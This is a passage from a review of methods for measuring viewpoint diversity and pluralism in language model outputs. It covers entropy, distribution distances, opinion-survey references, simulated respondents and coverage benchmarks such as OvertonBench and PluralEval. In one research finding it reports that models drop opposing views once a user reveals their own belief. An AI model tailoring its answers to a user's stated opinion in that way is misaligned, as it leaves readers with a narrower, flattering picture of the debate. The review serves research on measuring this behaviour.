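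The test of implication addresses the main weakness of embeddings, which is that they can treat contradictory statements as similar. The claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he is not have a cosine similarity of 0.94, but neither implies the other, so they belong in different clusters. When Wright and colleagues clustered the same claims by embedding alone, a language-model judge rated the clusters' coherence at 3.48 out of 5, compared with 4.17 for clusters based on implication.

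The final score is the effective number of clusters, which they call Hill-Shannon diversity. Their correction for incomplete samples, described earlier, relies on this estimate of completeness:

coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂),

where n is the number of claims, f₁ the number of clusters with one claim and f₂ the number with two. If 100 claims include ten clusters of one and five clusters of two, the coverage is 1 − 0.1 × 990/1000, or about 0.90. The next claim would then have a 10% chance of starting a new cluster.

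Variety among these claims is different from variety of moral positions. Averaged over topics, the score was 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model, and 3,110 for a set of web pages from an ordinary search. No topic has thousands of moral positions, so most of the clusters must be facts and descriptions, partly because the researchers had selected templates that ask for information. A hundred essays on nuclear weapons could include many different facts about treaties, tests and stockpiles and still all conclude that every country should disarm.

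The score also barely changes when a position is lost. If a topic had 2,621 equally common clusters and one of them was the claim that nuclear deterrence is morally acceptable, losing that cluster would lower the score by 0.04%. To measure viewpoint diversity with this method, one would have to keep only the claims that people give as reasons for a verdict and record which verdict each claim supports.

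### How finely to divide reasons

The effective number of reasons, like that of positions, rises as the categories become finer. This does not distort a comparison of two models under the same scheme if finer categories affect both equally, but otherwise it can reverse the result. Suppose a model used to mention trust, improvement, duty and discovery equally often, and now mentions only trust, but describes eight ways a lie can damage it, each equally often. With four broad categories, the effective number falls from 4 to 1. If each kind of damage has its own category, the number rises from 4 to 8, provided that the earlier answers mentioned only one kind.

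Mutual implication gives very fine categories. "Lying to a friend damages trust" follows from "lying to anyone damages trust", but the reverse isn't true, so the two would count as separate claims. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition ignores partial overlap. Their method also leaves some claims out of clusters they belong in, which makes a model look more diverse than it is. When their judge checked claims left out of a cluster, 13.8% belonged in it, compared with 0.4% for clusters based on embeddings alone.

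A fixed list keeps the categories the same across models, but a reason that isn't on the list must be counted under the nearest heading or left out. The boundaries between headings can also be somewhat arbitrary. Russo and colleagues chose 73 clusters because that number gave the best silhouette score, which compares how close items are to their own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. That score was only 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the expressions didn't form clearly separate groups. However, four of the five annotators independently proposed the same final list, which suggests that the 60 values are at least natural categories for people.

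When language models are asked to count viewpoints, they tend to split one viewpoint into several. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics from Kialo, a website that organises debates into arguments for and against. GPT-4o rewrote each opinion in five ways, borrowing style and detail from Reddit comments. The researchers then joined several of these texts into one passage and asked twelve models how many distinct opinions it contained. The best model, QwQ-32B, counted correctly in 36.2% of 500 passages, and GPT-4o did so in 29.2%.

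All twelve models were wrong on 47 of the passages. Of their 564 wrong answers on these passages, 71.5% were too high, 24.6% were too low, and the rest were invalid. One passage contained eight texts that expressed four opinions. Four of the texts argued that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity, and two argued that schools can spot early signs of distress. Nie and colleagues infer that models mistake differences of wording for differences of opinion. If so, a count that relies on such a model has the same flaw as distinct-n, because a model that gave one reason in many phrasings would appear to give many reasons.

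The result may exaggerate the problem. The 47 passages are the hardest in the set, and people also gave the exact number only 44.0% of the time. Their average error was 1.01 opinions, slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini's 0.94. The correct count is valid only if each rewritten text still contains one opinion, but the Reddit material could add others. One text argued that trophy hunting pays for conservation and also mentioned money for local communities, a separate opinion on Kialo's list. A model that counted two opinions there would be marked wrong, perhaps unfairly. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may count better.

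In a second task, models had to match a rewritten text to the original opinion. Qwen3-8B chose the correct opinion 83.6% of the time and an opinion on the correct side of the debate 92.4% of the time. The other models also identified the side more often than the exact opinion, so labels for reasons will probably be less accurate than labels for stance.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) used an embedding search and a language model that read both full lists to find considerations that only people or only models had raised about a dilemma. It counted a consideration as missing from one side's list only if both methods found it missing. This reduces false differences between the lists, but it also discards any real difference that one of the methods overlooks.

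### Stated reasons as padding

A model can mention a reason without relying on it. Many answers list several considerations before the verdict, and a value classifier counts each one whether or not it affects the conclusion. Longer answers would therefore tend to contain more values even if every verdict depended on the same one. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives some reason to suspect that the values models mention are not always the ones they act on. It tested ten models and found only weak alignment between the values they stated in a questionnaire and those reflected in their choices in practical scenarios.

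An experiment by Russo and colleagues suggests that stated values can affect verdicts. They sampled sets of values from those that people tend to mention on each topic, and told the models to judge the dilemmas with those values in mind. The average entropy rose from 0.46 to 0.52, which is weak evidence on its own because a model told to consider loyalty will probably mention it. The verdicts also moved closer to people's. The average gap between people and models in the share of "acceptable" verdicts was 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best earlier method. Sets built from six broad moral foundations, such as care and fairness, gave no such improvement, so the finer values seem to capture something that affects judgement.

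This shows that values supplied in a prompt can influence a verdict, but not that the values a model mentions unprompted do. A direct test would be to remove one consideration from the dilemma and see whether the verdict changes. But a measure of what readers encounter should still count any reason the answer develops properly, whatever role it played in producing the verdict. A reasonable compromise is to label the main reason in each answer separately from those it mentions in passing.

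### Rating a whole set at once

Some researchers avoid categories by showing a judge several answers and asking how diverse they are. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, did this to test a training method intended to preserve minority views. Their mathematical analysis explains why such views disappear. Suppose 80% of raters prefer one answer and 20% prefer another, and a model starts out giving both equally often. Standard training, at a typical setting, would lead it to give the first answer 99.9999% of the time.

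For each of 500 prompts, Slocum and colleagues sampled 16 answers and divided them into smaller pools. GPT-4o-mini rated pools of four from 1, for nearly identical viewpoints or approaches, to 5, for completely varied ones. It also rated the diversity of content and of surface form, using separate prompts. When the researchers raised the temperature so far that the answers became poor or unintelligible, GPT-4o-mini often rated them as less diverse on all three scales, while the embedding distance kept rising.

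The judge may well be right, since gibberish expresses no viewpoint. But the score then depends on quality as well as diversity, so it could fall because the answers converged or because they stopped making sense. The scale also counts different approaches to a topic as diversity of perspective, so four answers that reach the same verdict from different starting points could score highly.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) offers some support for this kind of judge. People and a language model compared sets of four responses from two models, and both generally rated the same model as more diverse. The paper describes their scores as highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 published pairs is only about 0.41. The judge seems better at identifying which of two models is more diverse overall than at measuring how much they differ on a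 particular prompt. The comparison also covered diversity in general, so it is weak evidence of whether people and judges agree on viewpoints.

Small pools make the loss of a rare position especially hard to detect. A position that appears in 2% of answers is present in only about 8% of pools of four, so losing it would leave more than nine in ten ratings unchanged. Even when a rating falls, it doesn't show which viewpoint was lost.

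## Distance between model and human opinion distributions

Entropy and the effective number of positions measure how evenly answers divide among positions, but not which positions are most common. Suppose a model's verdicts on the friendly lie change from 60% "wrong", 30% "it depends" and 10% "permissible" to 10%, 30% and 60%. The effective number stays at 2.45, although the majority verdict has changed from "wrong" to "permissible". To detect this change, one must compare the two sets of shares directly. One can compare a model in this way with its earlier version or with a human population, whose shares then serve as the reference distribution.

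### Three distances

Let P and Q be two sets of shares of the same positions, p₁, p₂ and so on, and q₁, q₂ and so on. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½(|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …).

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest share of answers that would have to change position to turn one distribution into the other. In the running example, where further training turns 60/30/10 into 97/3/0, it is ½(0.37 + 0.27 + 0.10) = 0.37.

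The Jensen–Shannon divergence comes from information theory and builds on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = p₁ log₂(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log₂(p₂/q₂) + ….

The KL divergence is infinite if Q lacks any position that P contains. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, M:

JS = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 bit. In the example, the average distribution M is 78.5/16.5/5, the two KL terms are 0.126 and 0.222 bits, and the divergence is 0.17 bits. Some researchers report its square root, which would be 0.42 here, or use natural logarithms, which would give 0.12 nats. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore ask researchers to report the version and the base.

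The answers have an order, with "it depends" between "wrong" and "permissible", but neither measure takes it into account. The Wasserstein distance does, because it is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered positions, it is the sum of the differences between the cumulative shares. These shares are 60%, 90% and 100% before training and 97%, 100% and 100% afterwards, so the distance is 0.37 + 0.10 = 0.47 steps, out of a possible 2.

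The table compares four sets of shares with the original 60/30/10.

| New shares | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon (bits) | Wasserstein (steps) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97/3/0, after further training | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 1.14 |
| 67/33/0, only "permissible" removed | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 1.89 |
| 80/10/10, all positions kept | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.89 |
| 10/30/60, majority reversed | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 2.45 |

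All three distances detect the reversal that entropy misses, but they are much worse at detecting the loss of a minority position. Removing the 10% view and rescaling the other two gives a Jensen–Shannon divergence of only 0.05 bits, the same as a shift to 80/10/10, which keeps all three views. The effective number doesn't distinguish these two cases either, and total variation and Wasserstein distance are both smaller for the removal than for the shift.

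KL(P‖Q) does become infinite after the removal, but it would also be infinite if the missing position had a share of only 0.1%, or if a small sample had missed it by chance. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting a distance together with a check on whether the rare answers are still present, which measures of coverage provide.

### Opinion polls as a reference

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, made this kind of comparison possible on a large scale. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research polls of Americans, with the answers of the whole sample and of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

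They used the probabilities a model assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word) when it is about to name its choice, rather than sampling answers. In their example, a question about whether easy access to guns contributes to violence, the log probabilities of options A to D are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating and rescaling them gives 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount", and about two in a million for "not too much" and "not at all" together.

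They chose the Wasserstein distance because most survey answers have an order. Suppose everyone in the population answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and one that always answers "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1 from the population, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. The score for agreement with a population, which they call alignment, is the average over questions of

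1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N the number of answers, leaving out refusals.

This score is hard to interpret without a point of comparison. Against a population that splits 60/30/10, a model that always outputs "wrong" has a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 and scores 0.75. A model that picks among the three answers at random also scores 0.75. The first model's answers vary less than the population's and the second's vary more, so studying diversity with this score requires entropy as well.

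Santurkar and colleagues found that on most topics, the models' answers matched the US public's about as closely as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change match each other. Each of the 60 groups of people used for comparison was closer to the public than any model was. Models that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback matched the public less closely than base models, which learn only to predict text. Part of the base models' advantage may come from uncertainty about how to answer, which spreads their probability over several options.

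Text-davinci-003, one of the models trained on human feedback, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99. To test whether its opinions were simply unusual or exaggerated those of some group, Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with each political group's answers, both as given and sharpened so that the most common answer dominated. The model's answers seemed to converge on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates, including more than 99% approval of Joe Biden. If the comparison had used only majority answers, the model would have looked highly representative of Democrats, even though it had lost the disagreement among them.

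On 500 contentious questions, asking for a group's perspective moved most models' answers only modestly closer to that group's. The models still represented some groups better than others.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the method to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), using GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset drawn from cross-national surveys. They tested one model, which Anthropic describes as trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. By default, its answers were closest to those of people in the US and some European and South American countries. Asking for a particular country's perspective made the answers more like those of people there, but the answers sometimes reflected harmful stereotypes. Translating a question into another language didn't necessarily make the answers more like those of its speakers.

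Similar comparisons are now common. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and counted 18 cases where researchers tested distributional pluralism against a named human reference, ten of them using countries or regions. They describe a 2026 measure, Cultural Divergence Preservation, which tests whether a model keeps the differences between countries at their true size. A model can match each country's opinions fairly closely and still make the countries look alike or exaggerate their differences.

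### Training data and base models as a reference

Researchers can also compare a model's output with the text it learned from. An early example, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024), takes an attribute of the text, such as the sentiment of a book review, and measures its dispersion, for example by its entropy. The paper uses the term "generative monoculture" for lower dispersion in generated text than in the source data.

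The study collected ten Goodreads reviews for each of 742 books and had five models write up to ten reviews of each book under every combination of settings. With Llama-2-chat, the average sentiment for a book was mostly above 0.85 on a 0-to-1 scale, while the human averages covered the whole scale. Neither changing the sampling settings nor prompting the models to write as a particular person was enough to fix this.

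Sentiment towards a book is close to a stance, so the finding suggests that negative opinions had become rare even about books that many readers disliked. The definition compares only two amounts of dispersion, so it would miss a model that reversed every verdict. Wu and colleagues address this by also plotting the averages, which show the direction of the change. A second weakness is that the choice of Goodreads was an educated guess, because developers rarely disclose their training data.

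In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) use base models as the reference. A base model and its further-trained version can answer the same prompts, whereas human texts differ from model outputs in audience and purpose as well as in opinion. They asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the request and 50 samples of each, and sorted the solutions mentioned into 48 topics. Peter and colleagues argue that this comparison underestimates the total loss of diversity, because a base model is already a compressed version of human writing. For the same reason, the comparison can't detect the loss of a view that the base model never expressed. The method also tracks only which solutions a model mentions, so it would miss a disagreement between two answers that both mention nuclear power.

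### The choice of population

OpinionQA covers only the US. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu note that most studies concern the US or a few countries, and argue that the right reference can also depend on the user's language and the historical period. Russo and colleagues used verdicts from Reddit commenters, who are a different, self-selected population.

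Opinion figures for a whole population can hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two groups of equal size, one of which favours option A by 80% to 20% while the other opposes it by the same margin. If a model swaps the two groups' opinions, the population still splits 50/50, so the total variation distance for the whole population is zero, although the distance for each group is 0.6.

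Dividing the population more finely exposes such errors but leaves fewer respondents in each group. Suppose a model matches a group's true split of 60/30/10 exactly. In a survey of 50 group members, chance alone would make the total variation distance about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.016 in a survey of 1,000. If the model left out the 10% view entirely, its distance from the true split would be only 0.10, so a survey of 50 people could easily be too small to show whether the view was missing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to report the size of each group and the uncertainty of its shares.

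The human answers also depend on how the survey asks for them. Santurkar and colleagues mention that some respondents may give the answer they consider socially acceptable, which is especially likely on moral questions. For example, a person might condemn the friendly lie in a survey but tell it in daily life. Surveys are still useful as a reference, but this is a reason to compare a model with more than one population and to distrust small differences between models.

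### Obtaining the model's shares

Researchers can estimate a model's shares from token probabilities, from a sample of answers, or by asking the model to state percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these methods aren't interchangeable. A model's estimate that 10% of people would permit the friendly lie shows knowledge of that view, but the model may still never express it when a user asks whether the lie is wrong.

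Token probabilities can reveal rare positions, even an answer that would appear once in a million samples. But they describe a choice among labelled options, and can change with the order or lettering of those options. Rescaling also discards the probability of anything else the model might have written. If "A" has a probability of 0.006, "B" has 0.004, and the rest belongs to words that would begin an explanation, the rescaled shares are 60% and 40%, although the model would pick a letter only 1% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompts and a different option order, and their findings held.

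Sampling gives the answers that users would see, but measuring rare positions this way requires the large samples calculated earlier. The results also depend on the sampling settings. At temperature 0, a model that assigns 60% probability to "wrong" and 30% and 10% to the other two answers outputs "wrong" every time.

A more basic objection is that people rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to free text, and *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* criticises earlier work on homogenisation for relying on closed questions. The concern is serious because Faulborn and colleagues found that ratings and free text often imply different political leanings. Refusals are another sign of a gap between multiple-choice answers and free text. Developers encourage models to avoid taking sides on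 contentious issues, but some of these models refused only 1% to 2% of the time in OpinionQA.

The main argument for surveys is that experts have already written and tested the questions, and thousands of people have answered them. To keep this advantage while studying realistic output, researchers can ask a model the same questions in open-ended form and have a judge assign each answer to one of the survey's options. The judge's errors then affect the measured distance. For example, if the judge mistakenly assigned a few answers to a position that people hold but the model never expresses, the KL divergence would be finite when it should be infinite.

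### Whether a model should match the population

A model that matches a population's opinions also reproduces the harmful ones, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Partly for this reason, Santurkar and colleagues describe OpinionQA as a probe rather than a benchmark to optimise. They add that no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion.

How closely a model's opinion distribution should match the human one depends on the model's purpose. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish describing what people believe from deciding how to act on it. A model that estimates public opinion should match the share of people who hold each view. One that helps people think through a moral problem might give a view held by 10% of people as much space as one held by 60%, and its distance from the population would then be a sign that it works as intended.

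The objection is weaker when the distance is used to detect a loss of viewpoints. A large distance is then a reason to find out which position shrank and whether that was intended. When the reference is the model's own earlier output, nobody needs to assume that the original shares were right. Someone still has to judge whether losing a particular view is bad, because the distance doesn't measure that.

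### Which views go together

A model can match the population on every question and still lose viewpoints, because people hold combinations of views. Suppose that half of a population condemns lying to a friend, half condemns breaking a promise to one, and the two opinions are unrelated. A quarter of the people then hold each of the four combinations. A model simulates this population, but half of its simulated people condemn both acts and the other half accept both. The shares on each question are right, so the distance on each question is zero. But the effective number of combinations has fallen from 4 to 2, because no simulated person condemns one act and accepts the other. The loss is visible when the distance is calculated over combinations, where the total variation is 0.5.

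*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) reports that simulated physicists and philosophers of science differed from real ones by 8.4 and 8.9 percentage points on average, and describes the resemblance as very close. But an average difference can't show whether the simulated individuals combine their views as real people do, which is a problem for studies that use simulated respondents.

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) collected the profiles of 277 philosophers, including their specialisms and where they took their doctorates, and had models answer 100 questions from a survey of the profession as each philosopher. They count seven models, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they fine-tuned. Philosophers are a useful reference for moral questions because they have studied these questions for years and still disagree.

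On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the real philosophers' answers to each question had an average variance of 0.062, while the models' ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also stereotyped philosophers by specialty. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but the average gap in the simulations was 69 points. Such exaggeration leaves out specialists who disagree with their field's usual view, even if the overall share holding each view stays about right.

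To compare combinations of views, Shi and Haupt calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, once for the real philosophers and once for each model's simulated ones. If a model preserved how the philosophers combine views, pairs with a high correlation among the real philosophers would also have a high correlation among the simulated ones. The two sets of correlations were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16 between them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a lower one for every other model.

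The models are probably better than this figure suggests. The real philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered, so each question has about 53 human answers. If answering one question was independent of answering another, only about 10 people answered both questions in any given pair. A correlation based on 10 people has a standard error of about 0.33, and even with all 53 it would be about 0.14. The human correlations are therefore noisy, and even a perfect simulation would have scored well below 1.

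The low variance is better established, but the sampling method may explain part of it. Shi and Haupt used temperature 0, so each simulated philosopher gave the model's most probable answer for that profile. If a model assigned a 60% probability to one answer and 40% to another for every profile, all 277 simulated philosophers would have given the first answer. They list the effect of temperature as future work.

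Their fine-tuning experiment shows that a model's pattern of views can become more like the human one while the variety of its views falls. After they trained Llama on philosophers' answers to an earlier survey, the overall distribution of its correlations moved closer to the human one, with the KL divergence falling from 0.155 to 0.062. But the average entropy of its answers fell from 0.66 to 0.61 bits, and on 15 questions all the simulated philosophers gave the same answer.

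Population shares also don't show whether variety lies between individuals or within them. Suppose that in one population, 60% of people always call the friendly lie wrong, 30% always say it depends, and 10% always permit it. In another, every person gives each answer with those same probabilities. If everyone is asked twice, all the members of the first population repeat their answer, but only 46% of the second do (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). In van Dam's terms, the effective number of 2.45 lies entirely between people in the first case and entirely within them in the second. Sampling one model many times is more like the second case, even when the model's shares match those of the first.

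*One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) measured this difference in ten open models, though not with moral questions. In one task, people had chosen which of 88 colours they most associated with a word. They did this twice for each word, so the data show variation within a person as well as between people. The other task asked which of two animals or US politicians was more similar to a third. The researchers simulated individuals by varying the temperature or the text of the prompt.

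Murthy and colleagues found that no model matched the human population's diversity, and that models trained on human or AI feedback were generally less diverse than versions without that training. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than describing a persona did. Such noise can make simulated individuals differ, but it gives no reason to expect their differences to resemble those between real people.

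## Coverage of human perspectives

Coverage is the share of a reference set of human perspectives that a model's output represents. It directly tests whether a minority view has disappeared, which distances between distributions are poor at showing.

To measure it, researchers collect what people think about a question and group their answers into distinct views. They then decide for each view whether the model's output represents it. If W is the set of views and C the subset that the output represents,

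coverage = |C| / |W|,

where the bars stand for the number of views in a set.

Suppose 13 people form four factions of 5, 4, 2 and 2, and an answer represents two of them. Its unweighted coverage is 2/4, or 0.5, whichever two they are. Weighting each faction by its size gives a coverage of 9/13 (0.69) if the answer represents the two largest factions and 4/13 (0.31) if it represents the two smallest. Unweighted coverage is suited to finding lost minority views, but it depends more on where researchers draw the boundaries between factions. If they split the faction of five into two groups, an answer that represents both groups and the faction of four has an unweighted coverage of 3/5 instead of 2/4, while its weighted coverage stays at 0.69.

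Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated Swiss lawmakers to test whether statements from their deliberation captured more of the views within a party than the party's official communications did.

### OvertonBench

Coverage of a single answer is a natural measure of Overton pluralism, the ideal of presenting every reasonable view in one response. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* by asking 1,208 Americans whether an answer represented their own view. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political topics such as gun control, and 45 were about values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

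Each participant answered three questions, so each question had about 60 participants. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. They also rated answers from eight models on the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).

An algorithm adapted from Polis then grouped people who had voted alike. Using votes avoids two problems described earlier: embeddings can place opposite stances together, and language models overcount viewpoints. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters. Some of that gap is guaranteed because the algorithm formed the clusters from the same votes, but the gap is large enough to suggest real differences of opinion.

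A model covers a cluster if the cluster's members rate the model's answer at least 4 on average. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over all questions. The table gives scores that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted by cluster size | Political questions | Values questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
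| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

On average, an answer covered 39% of the clusters. The differences between models were small, and on the unweighted score for all questions only Gemma differed significantly from the average. The ranking depended on the subject. DeepSeek V3 came last on political questions and first on values, while o4-mini came first on political questions and second to last on values. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a cluster as covered if any of the eight answers reached it, coverage rose to 69%.

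Only DeepSeek V3 had a weighted score above 0.524, the score of a hypothetical answer that covered only the largest cluster on every question. Models therefore often failed to satisfy even the largest group. The cut-off may be partly responsible, because it affects large and small clusters differently. If each person had a 40% chance of giving an answer a 5 and otherwise gave it a 2, the expected rating would be 3.2. A cluster of 40 people would then almost never reach an average of 4, but a cluster of one would do so 40% of the time.

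On the question about gay conversion therapy, Claude's answer covered 2 of 13 clusters (an unweighted score of 0.15) but 82% of the participants (a weighted score of 0.82). The published shares imply that 61 people took part and that each of the other 11 clusters had a single member. The unweighted score counts each of those 11 people as a separate viewpoint. That may be right for some of them, but others may have voted erratically. Reading what they wrote would help distinguish the two cases.

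The average rating also differs from the paper's formal definition, under which an answer covers a view if a majority of the people who hold it feel represented. If three people in a cluster give a 5 and two give a 1, the average is 3.4, so the cluster counts as missed even though most of its members feel represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cut-offs from 3.6 to 4. The top three models stayed the same, but the median rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the original order was only 0.64, which corresponds to 5 of the 28 pairs of models switching order.

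### Coverage and political neutrality

An answer can look neutral while representing few people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with slant scores from Model Slant, a project in which people judged whether answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Across the seven models and 15 questions in both studies, models with higher coverage tended to be judged more slanted towards Democrats (the correlation between coverage and slant score was −0.41, where negative slant scores mean a lean towards Democrats). Their explanation is that a generic centrist answer seems neutral because it leaves out minority views, whereas an answer that includes several views may seem biased.

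The explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak support for it. With only seven models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance more than a third of the time if coverage and slant were unrelated. The comparison does show that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Model Slant ranked o4-mini as the second most slanted model, but o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions.

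### Predicting the ratings

Surveying over a thousand people for every new model is expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings on the political questions. The prompt contained what a participant had written and their ratings of other models' answers. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's other seven ratings gave an error of 0.70, so Gemini added little.

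The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between predicted and human scores, but seven of the eight scores in each predicted ranking were human ratings. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with predictions at a time and averaged the result over all eight models. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Most of the disagreement concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranks seventh by human ratings and first by predictions. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68.

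Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend the automatic version as a first filter before a human study. Even then, keeping many candidates seems safest, since the automatic version can badly misjudge an individual model.

### Reference sets from existing text

Researchers can use opinions that people have already published instead of running a survey. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildSCOPE, a dataset built from about 1,200 Reddit threads on personal conflicts, economics and politics. Its method, PluralEval, splits comments into single opinions, clusters the opinions within each thread and summarises each cluster. A language model then judges whether a generated answer implies each summary.

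Two people checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 80%. Mundada and colleagues report that most of the errors were lenient, with the judge accepting opinions on the right topic that differed subtly from the summary. If the judge accepted half of the 100 pairs, and all 20 errors were false acceptances, then 40% of the accepted matches were wrong, and a reported coverage of 0.60 could mean a true coverage of 0.36. Mundada and colleagues argue that the leniency doesn't affect comparisons between models because it applies to all of them. That would hold if the leniency were equal, but a model that mentions many topics in passing gives the judge more opportunities for a false match.

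The main finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes, because models then tend to leave out opposing views. In one check, revealing the user's belief also lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying which of two opinions had received more votes in the forum on personal conflicts, from 77.4% to 71.2%. Coverage measured with neutral prompts may therefore overstate the range of views users see when they mention their own opinion first.

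PluralEval pools the views from several samples. A peer reviewer objected that users normally read one answer, so coverage should be an average over single answers. If a model picks one of four views at random each time, a single answer has a coverage of 0.25, while ten pooled answers have an expected coverage of 0.94. Pooled coverage measures what the model can express, while average coverage measures what a typical reader encounters. Sorensen and colleagues suggested drawing multiple samples to simulate an Overton window, but that helps readers only if someone combines the samples for them.

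### Single topics and combinations of topics

A model may mention every topic that people mention without combining those topics as people do. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), Majer, Šnajder and Tutek study this with book reviews. They cluster sentences into aspects of a book and treat the combination of aspects in a review as its perspective. They then compare the model's reviews with an equally large sample of human reviews.

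Suppose that each human review of a novel discusses two of four aspects (plot, prose, characters and ending), and that all six possible pairs appear across the reviews. If a model writes only about plot and prose or about characters and ending, it covers all four aspects but only two of the six pairs. Its coverage is therefore 1 for aspects and 0.33 for perspectives. Similarly, a model might respond to a moral question by mentioning honesty in some answers and kindness in others, but never both in the same answer, so nobody would read an argument about how to weigh them.

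A model covers an aspect if even one of its reviews mentions it, so Majer and colleagues also compared how often the aspects appeared. They found that models which covered a topic often did so sporadically. Good coverage therefore did not guarantee distributional pluralism. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generally covered more topics than GPT-4.1, so a larger model was not necessarily better. For the OLMo models, raising the temperature affected coverage more than asking for a persona did.

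### Coverage without categories

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, dispense with clusters and count individual human responses. They embed all the human and model texts and set a radius ε, the median distance from a human response to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour. For a set H of human responses and a set M of model responses,

coverage = share of H that lies within ε of at least one member of M,

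in-boundary rate = share of M that lies within ε of at least one member of H.

A second human sample, the same size as the model's, goes through the same procedure. This comparison is useful because no finite sample can be expected to cover every response in another. Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on three tasks: listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. The table gives averages over the models at two temperatures.

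| Task | Coverage: 0.3 / 1.0 / humans | In-boundary rate: 0.3 / 1.0 / humans |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.21 / 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.92 / 0.90 |
| Unrelated words | 0.22 / 0.55 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.93 |
| Fan fiction | 0.40 / 0.53 / 0.89 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.90 |

The models covered far fewer human responses than the second human sample did, and the gap was largest for unusual responses. Raising the temperature increased coverage substantially but also produced more outputs outside the human range. Each model added to the pool increased coverage by less than the one before, and the full pool still covered less than the second human sample, even though the pool contained more responses.

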